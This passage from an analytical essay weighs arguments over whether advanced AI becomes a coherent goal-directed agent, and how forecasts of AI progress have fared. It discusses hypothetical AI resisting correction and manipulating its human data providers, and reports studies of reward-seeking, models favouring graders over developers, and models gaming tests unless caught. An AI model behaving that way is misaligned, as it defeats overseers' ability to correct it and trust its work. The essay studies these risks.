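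Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly claims only "non-zero pressure", and only for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. That claim is plausible, but it is much too weak to justify confidence in extinction.

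### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a way to make the premise precise. A selection theorem would establish what kind of agent a process such as evolution, machine learning or market competition favours across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants such theorems to cover what an agent's goals and world model consist of, how these parts connect, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. Coherence theorems already have roughly this form. If one strategy dominates another, a process that rewards performance should favour the dominant one, all else equal.

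Much of the difficulty lies in that last condition. A network that would fall for a money pump loses no reward if nobody offers it that pump during training, and removing the weakness might use capacity that would earn more reward elsewhere. Wentworth says that neither the assumptions of coherence theorems nor the agents they describe are quite right for the real world. For example, the theorems assume a fixed menu of bets. They failed when Wentworth tried to apply them to financial markets, because a market has internal state. The best strategies for such a system balance several utility functions and need not maximise any single one.

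A later reviewer of the post hoped that selection theorems would do for AI what complexity theory does for algorithms. Any method of sorting a list of *n* items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, whatever the hardware or programming language. A comparable result about training would hold even for architectures nobody has invented yet. But the reviewer doubted that "agent" was the right category to prove things about, since language models are powerful before fine-tuning and don't fit it well.

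Theorists have since made some progress on beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem assumes an agent that can pursue whatever goal it is given, so it doesn't show whether training will give a system goals of its own, or what those goals would be.

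### Many services or many drives

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be a single agent. Companies build systems to do particular jobs, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. A large enough collection of these services, which Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services, could do anything people want done, including developing new services. AI research would speed up as services took over more of it, without any one system rewriting itself. Each service might optimise very hard within its job, but the collection would have no overall utility function to maximise.

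Yudkowsky answered a similar proposal from Ngo by saying that the danger lies in the work itself. He compared asking for safely weak systems that do world-saving tasks to asking for "nonwet water". Shah offered concrete jobs for limited systems: labelling the parts of a neural network in plain language, rewriting the network as readable code, and searching for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that "AI that helps with alignment" can refer to very different things. A system that could write the textbook of the future would be powerful enough to kill everyone, while one that helps with literature reviews would be safe but make little difference. Shah's proposals amounted to clever new ways of training networks to explain other networks, and Yudkowsky did not expect these to be enough. In his view, better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their systems were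 planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah pointed out that developers could change a system by training it on the bad inputs they found.

Drexler's view also faces a commercial objection. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers will pay more for systems that act on their own, and that such systems will also learn better. AI companies have moved toward agents that carry out long tasks. This weakens the case that services will stay passive, but an agent that finishes an assigned job and stops is still much closer to Drexler's picture than to a system with one permanent goal.

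Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), challenges the premise within a single network. When a learner gets a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it, so they are more likely to run again in similar situations. A baby that drinks some juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. Over time the baby acquires many such drives, or shards, each active only in some contexts. On this theory, a trained AI system would act on a changing combination of shards, with no single goal and no particular concern for reward itself.

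Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022) that a capable system will reflect on its drives and resolve conflicts among them, and that developers can't count on the drive they wanted surviving the process. This is Grace's first route, self-reform. Like the contract between John and David over their pizza, it leaves open how the bargaining would go. Yudkowsky had told Shah in 2021 that training produces "shards of inner optimization", so the two camps disagree less about what early training produces than about what happens to it later.

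*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same thing more cautiously. In this model, training favours patterns that bring about their own selection. A motivation is a pattern that makes an AI more likely to take actions predicted to lead to some result, which might be world domination or a closing bracket after every opening bracket in a piece of code. An AI can therefore have motivations in this sense without a coherent long-term goal.

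### Shah's doubt about the goals

Shah accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument than Drexler would. He agreed that plans with very large effects need consequentialist reasoning, that this reasoning is a major source of danger, and that people will build systems capable of it. But he thought there was a real chance that the reasoning would be directed at a good enough goal without much special effort. He also expected partial safety measures to raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal, and he expected people to coordinate against the riskiest projects.

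When Shah asked for a concrete story, Yudkowsky imagined scaling up something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games. In his story, the scaled-up system plays every video game, predicts text and images, and practises tasks with robots. Eventually it works out that some of its problems involve the humans who produce its data, and starts manipulating them. Yudkowsky saw this as continuous with learning how Goombas, the walking mushrooms in Super Mario Brothers, affect what appears on the screen. Shah agreed that something like this would happen eventually.

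They disagreed about whether developers could prevent it by training the system on situations that people can judge. In Shah's version, a system drafts replies to messages and users rate them. Yudkowsky answered that this works only where the AI is too weak to do damage or fool its raters, and that any task that could save the world lies far outside those situations. Shah noted that a self-driving robot trained only on blue cars can still drive a red one. Yudkowsky agreed that learning can carry over, as it did when people left the savanna for space, but said, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

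To explain why one would carry over and not the other, Yudkowsky pointed to an example from Soares. A plan for sending a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it extends naturally to stopping people from filling the room with fog. A planner has reasons to protect its plans from interference, including interference by its makers. Yudkowsky added that MIRI had tried for years to design a corrigible planner and always ended up with something that conflicted with coherence. Those failures are evidence that the problem is difficult, but they fall well short of a proof. The reviewer of *Selection Theorems* at first presented the conflict as something like an impossibility theorem, then added in a footnote that Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, considered it more of a "research intuition".

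Shah concluded that there was no strong reason to expect the training to go either right or wrong. He thought that training on an objective could produce a system that doesn't care about that objective, whereas Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly would. Expected-utility theory can't be used to settle this disagreement, because it works equally well for any goal.

### Two measurements of coherence

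Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that a utility function can describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, repeating each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

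The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle of the kind that money pumps exploit, compared with the quarter expected if a model settled each pair by coin flip. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

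The lottery result is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction, made to Ngo, that trained networks would come to weigh outcomes by something like their probabilities. But he was talking about how a system divides resources among plans, while Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer. Their method also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley cares about, because a model had to answer "A" or "B". They measured completeness by how decisively the model answered, and a model that always picked the first option would look exactly indifferent once they averaged over both orders of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised the forced choice and found that the value GPT-4o appears to place on lives in different countries depends heavily on whether it may give a neutral answer.

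*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model fails when it attempts the same task many times. Its conclusion sounds like the opposite of the one above, but it measures something different. A model's average squared error is the square of its bias (how far its average answer is from the right one) plus its variance (how much its answers scatter). If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 has an error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

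Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. To check whether harder questions explained this, the researchers split the attempts at each question by length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

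RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" by this definition, yet it hardly ever makes a mistake. RobertM also argued that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that a small model's consistent errors show a lack of ability and have little to do with misaligned goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers might come from the questions rather than the models.

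In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the paper's co-authors apologised for a hasty blog summary and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. But the co-author defended the measurement on the grounds that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, without aiming at either kind, so it is worth finding out which kind remains. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show up as bias, but only if the tests included situations in which it would act on that goal. Another commenter thought the paper missed the original argument, which is that useful long-range planning requires coherence, not that any particular AI systems will have it. Understood this way, the argument isn't threatened by the new data, but it also can't show that the systems people are now building will become coherent planners.

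The two papers are compatible because a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still fail erratically on long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues turned the variation between a model's answers into probabilities and then checked whether the resulting preferences were consistent with one another. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation itself. Low coherence on either measure does not make a system harmless. One of RobertM's commenters noted that Google is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees, but far more capable.

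### Measuring what reinforcement learning favours

Some researchers now study the selection process directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In that equation, selection changes how common a trait is in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, and training gives those answers a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1. The trait's share rises to 0.3 out of 1.1, or about 27%. A trait can spread this way without being rewarded itself. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits positively correlated with that quality spread, negatively correlated traits decline, and traits that no action displays can't change.

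In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalise this approach. Their Trait Selection Decomposition expresses the pressures on a trait during reinforcement learning as measurable quantities, and they checked it on real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and then does it. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training can likewise let reward-seeking win even if it starts out rarer than other strategies.

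This is the closest thing yet to the selection theory that Wentworth asked for, and it partly supports MIRI, since a general strategy can beat a collection of special-purpose habits. But the strategy it singles out is getting a high score on the task at hand, which is different from wanting to reshape the world. That strategy can also be hard to detect, because a model pursuing a high score can behave just like one that simply wants to do the job. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but does the job properly because it works out that a grader would probably notice.

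### Understanding human values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had removed a difficulty MIRI once stressed. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her clear. To prevent this, the wisher would have to spell out nearly everything people value. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 can tell a rescue from an explosion, and can judge most ordinary outcomes about as well as a typical person. Developers therefore have something close to a usable specification of human values, which they can consult and train other systems against. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard to obtain such a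 specification in a form people could use, not that MIRI had said AI would never understand values.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that this misread the old argument. MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want, and Bensinger had written a 2013 post called *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*. The hard part is getting the system to pursue human values, and knowing them well isn't enough to make it do so.

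Barnett is right that a working evaluator of outcomes is useful, and that nobody could have written one by hand. But a developer who trains a planner to score well on that evaluator still faces the problem Yudkowsky raised with Shah, because the evaluator has to score plans unlike any that people have rated. A powerful planner might also learn which plans get high scores, including those the evaluator scores too highly.

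Some experiments now bear on the difference between knowing and caring. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. This result is hard to interpret because Khan and colleagues found that such choices are sensitive to a neutral option. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a cleaner test. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Every version had information about what both sides wanted, but later versions chose what the grader wanted more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before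 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

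## How theory and trend extrapolation have performed as forecasts

Ngo wanted a record of successful predictions, and there is more of one to examine now than in 2021. Most of it concerns when powerful AI will arrive and how abruptly, with little on whether trained systems become expected-utility maximisers. On timing and abruptness, Yudkowsky's reasoning from general principles competed with trend extrapolation, which is forecasting by continuing a measured past pattern.

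### Biological anchors

The most detailed extrapolation was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra, then a senior researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation such training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the figure, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. One starts with the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. For others, Cotra assumed a neural network comparable to the brain and calculated how much training it would need if it had to learn from tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. The largest is the total computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history, most of it by nematode worms. According to Epoch AI, a research group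 that measures trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across these guesses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

Cotra then projected effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. It grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper, or researchers find better algorithms. Transformative AI becomes affordable once effective compute reaches the amount needed to train it.

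A simplified example shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose training transformative AI takes 10^35 operations, a trillion times the roughly 10^23 used for GPT-3. Closing that gap takes about 22 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, but less than 12 if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Cotra's full model spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude and limited how far algorithms could improve. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the model's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

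Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec was nearly right about the speed of future supercomputers, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

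Yudkowsky also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computation that old methods need. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky estimated that this would make AI about 50 times more efficient in 2021 than in 2006, so a researcher with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power could have matched any 2021 result. He thought this absurd because nobody in 2006 knew how to get good results from very large networks.

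He gave no date of his own but argued that Cotra's was too late. He reasoned that either deep learning would lead to powerful AI fairly soon, or researchers would have decades to find something better and would probably find it before the 2050s.

### Scoring the anchors

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these claims with what happened. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data showed their efficiency tripling each year. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 Cotra had expected.

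Cotra had warned that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. It relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet found the easy improvements.

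In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's that also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. The correction moved the model's median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and that one bad input caused the error. But the new median can't yet be checked against what happens, so for now it only matches current opinion. And because the correction was made in 2025, it can't count as an advance prediction.

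Alexander also finds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Progress has mostly come from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. He still considers Yudkowsky's either-or argument about timing "basically on the mark", because deep learning succeeded early.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that his criticism of the method still stands. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel. It doesn't work when one of the quantities has no bearing on the answer, and they saw no reason why the computation done by ancient worms should be relevant to training a neural network. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle, but his critics thought a process that produced such strange extremes gave little reason to trust the middle.

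They also disputed whether the paradigm had held. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by training them to reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 used much less than the hundredfold increase in training computation that had separated earlier generations. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky meant a bigger change than this. But Yudkowsky wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Algorithms that triple in efficiency every year cut costs about ninefold in the same period. He had also noted that a forecaster could adjust this rate of improvement to get a reassuring answer.

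Yudkowsky identified the weak point, and Cotra's measure of progress made it possible to find out how weak it was. Later forecasters have kept the measure and largely dropped the biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had praised Cotra's framework as the best available, put in his own numbers and got a median of around 2030. The AI Futures Project, which he leads, still expresses its requirement in effective compute, but sets it using the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Yudkowsky objects that a framework that can give either 2030 or 2050 mostly reflects the intuitions of whoever chooses the inputs, while Kokotajlo says working with the model changed his intuitions.

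None of this tests expected-utility theory. Yudkowsky's argument about timing needs only the premise that researchers look for cheaper methods and sometimes find them.

### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had predicted in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

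Christiano argues on economic grounds that AI will speed up research gradually. If an AI system could take over the world, a slightly worse one built six months earlier could have made its owners a fortune, so somebody would have built it. People look hardest for improvements where the rewards are large, which leaves few big ones for a newcomer to find. He expects AI to double the pace of AI research at some point, then again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. People would see the extremely fast progress coming.

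Yudkowsky answered that small changes in a design can have huge effects. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, almost none remain after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. He added that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this gave a reason why AI might be different but did not show that it would be.

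Christiano wanted to bet with Yudkowsky, and said that if Yudkowsky was going to claim that events like the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had vindicated him, he should say beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky found this hard because both of them predicted the near future by extending current trends. He described his own scenario as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, which would leave him no way to collect on a bet. Christiano replied that he was fine with a disagreement with no observable consequences, but that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim credit for predictions.

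Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their forecasts for Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its income to start small and roughly double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. His forecast was honest about his uncertainty, but it was so broad that almost nothing Codex did could count against him.

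Christiano was willing to make specific forecasts, which included a success and a failure. He expected investment in AI to grow into the trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, a scenario that Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The boom in data centres since then is much closer to Christiano's picture, although AI revenues have not reached the trillions he described. He also predicted that competition would reduce the high markup on Nvidia's chips. Instead, Nvidia's profits and margins rose sharply as demand for AI chips grew. Yudkowsky had declined to predict otherwise, so this does not count as a success for him.

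### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, about how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of an AI winning gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem below 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

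Yudkowsky and Christiano scored the bet in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. On a simple calculation, an observer who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. Christiano withdrew his advice to update this way when a reader objected that neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question.

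In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky therefore won the one bit of forecasting credit at stake between him and Christiano. The models failed on the hardest problem, the sixth, and Christiano had said beforehand that he would change his views less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem.

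Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why the medal was weak evidence of progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates problems on a difficulty scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. That year the sixth problem rated 50, and the other five rated 25 or less. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. With a more typical mix of problems, the same models might have missed gold.

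Christiano had also warned in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a sudden jump there would not contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He called the bet a test of his intuition about an area he had never worked in. The bet barely tested Yudkowsky's theory either, since neither coherence nor consequentialism implies a probability of 16%, and one commenter thought that most deep learning researchers would have given a higher one.

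### GPT-3, conversation and science

Yudkowsky's claims about language models, in his discussion with Ngo, were closer to his theory. He held that GPT-3 worked by learning a vast number of shallow patterns, while real science needs deep thought, which involves planning, noticing obstacles and inventing new concepts. He and Ngo tried to work out what this implied.

Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-3 showed capabilities advancing faster than he had expected. He counted it as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the capabilities AI would have before it became general, Yudkowsky couldn't think of anything in particular.

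Yudkowsky thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with general AI systems that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own corporations but still weren't much good at science. He was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers, and that a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture, more layers and more training would not either. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics by shallow means, as it had with Go, and Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science.

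AI systems did reach Olympiad gold in mathematics first, in July 2025, when they were still doing little to speed up AI research. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that they were working their way through tasks that take people hours, but that recursive self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects". By then, people had been holding fluent conversations with ChatGPT for more than three years.

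This fits the ordering that Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected, so it favours neither. The long gap between fluent conversation and good independent research counts mildly against Yudkowsky, though the systems he described were also supposed to be running companies. His prediction about GPT-5 is harder to score because OpenAI also trained its later models to reason, rather than only adding layers to GPT-3.

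Yudkowsky had allowed for one surprise, that an AI might do science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. The Olympiad models did something a little like this. Epoch AI noted that on the easiest problem, they used paragraphs of algebra to prove a step that Chen explains in one sentence. Yudkowsky expected deep thought to be dangerous, but nobody has a way to measure how deep a thought is. Without one, he could call any success shallow if no catastrophe followed, so depth is the part of his view that most needs a definition.

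### Yudkowsky's wider record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people who worry about AI give Yudkowsky's probabilities too much weight. As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten human survival by about 2010 and thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI by around then. Garfinkel also cited later, more debatable cases, including Yudkowsky's confidence in coherence arguments before Shah and others criticised them, and his debate with Hanson over self-improving AI.

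Yudkowsky and several readers objected that the list included opinions he had formed in his teens and early twenties and had long since publicly abandoned. They also thought it was one-sided because it left out his biggest success, taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously years before almost anyone else. Garfinkel had said that he left the review unbalanced because his readers already knew about the successes.

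The objection about age has some merit. In his dialogue on biological anchors, Yudkowsky quotes his own 1999 estimate that self-improving AI would arrive in 2020, and says he now argues differently. But like his present forecasts, his early errors were confident predictions of drastic change, derived from general arguments that he found compelling at the time. He was right that the subject would matter, which is good evidence of his judgement about what to study but weaker evidence for any particular probability, such as near-certainty that AI will kill everyone.

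In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, proposed predicting future AI from current machine learning systems, human beings, and thought experiments about what an ideal optimiser would do. Current systems are a good guide to small changes, but they can mislead when larger models start to behave in new ways. Thought experiments can reveal such possibilities early, for instance that a system that understood its training might behave well only until the training ended. Steinhardt found them much less reliable about details, so he wanted forecasters to weigh all three. The proposal fits Yudkowsky's record, since his warnings about what to look for have held up better than his specifics.

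### Why forecasters and AI-risk experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has compared people who worry about AI with people who have good forecasting records. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

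The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

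The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence before they would predict otherwise. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same trouble finding a bet, although both expected AI to transform the world.

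In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI system winning IMO gold by 2025. The experts gave 8.6%, which was close to Christiano's figure and well below Yudkowsky's. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. On the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.
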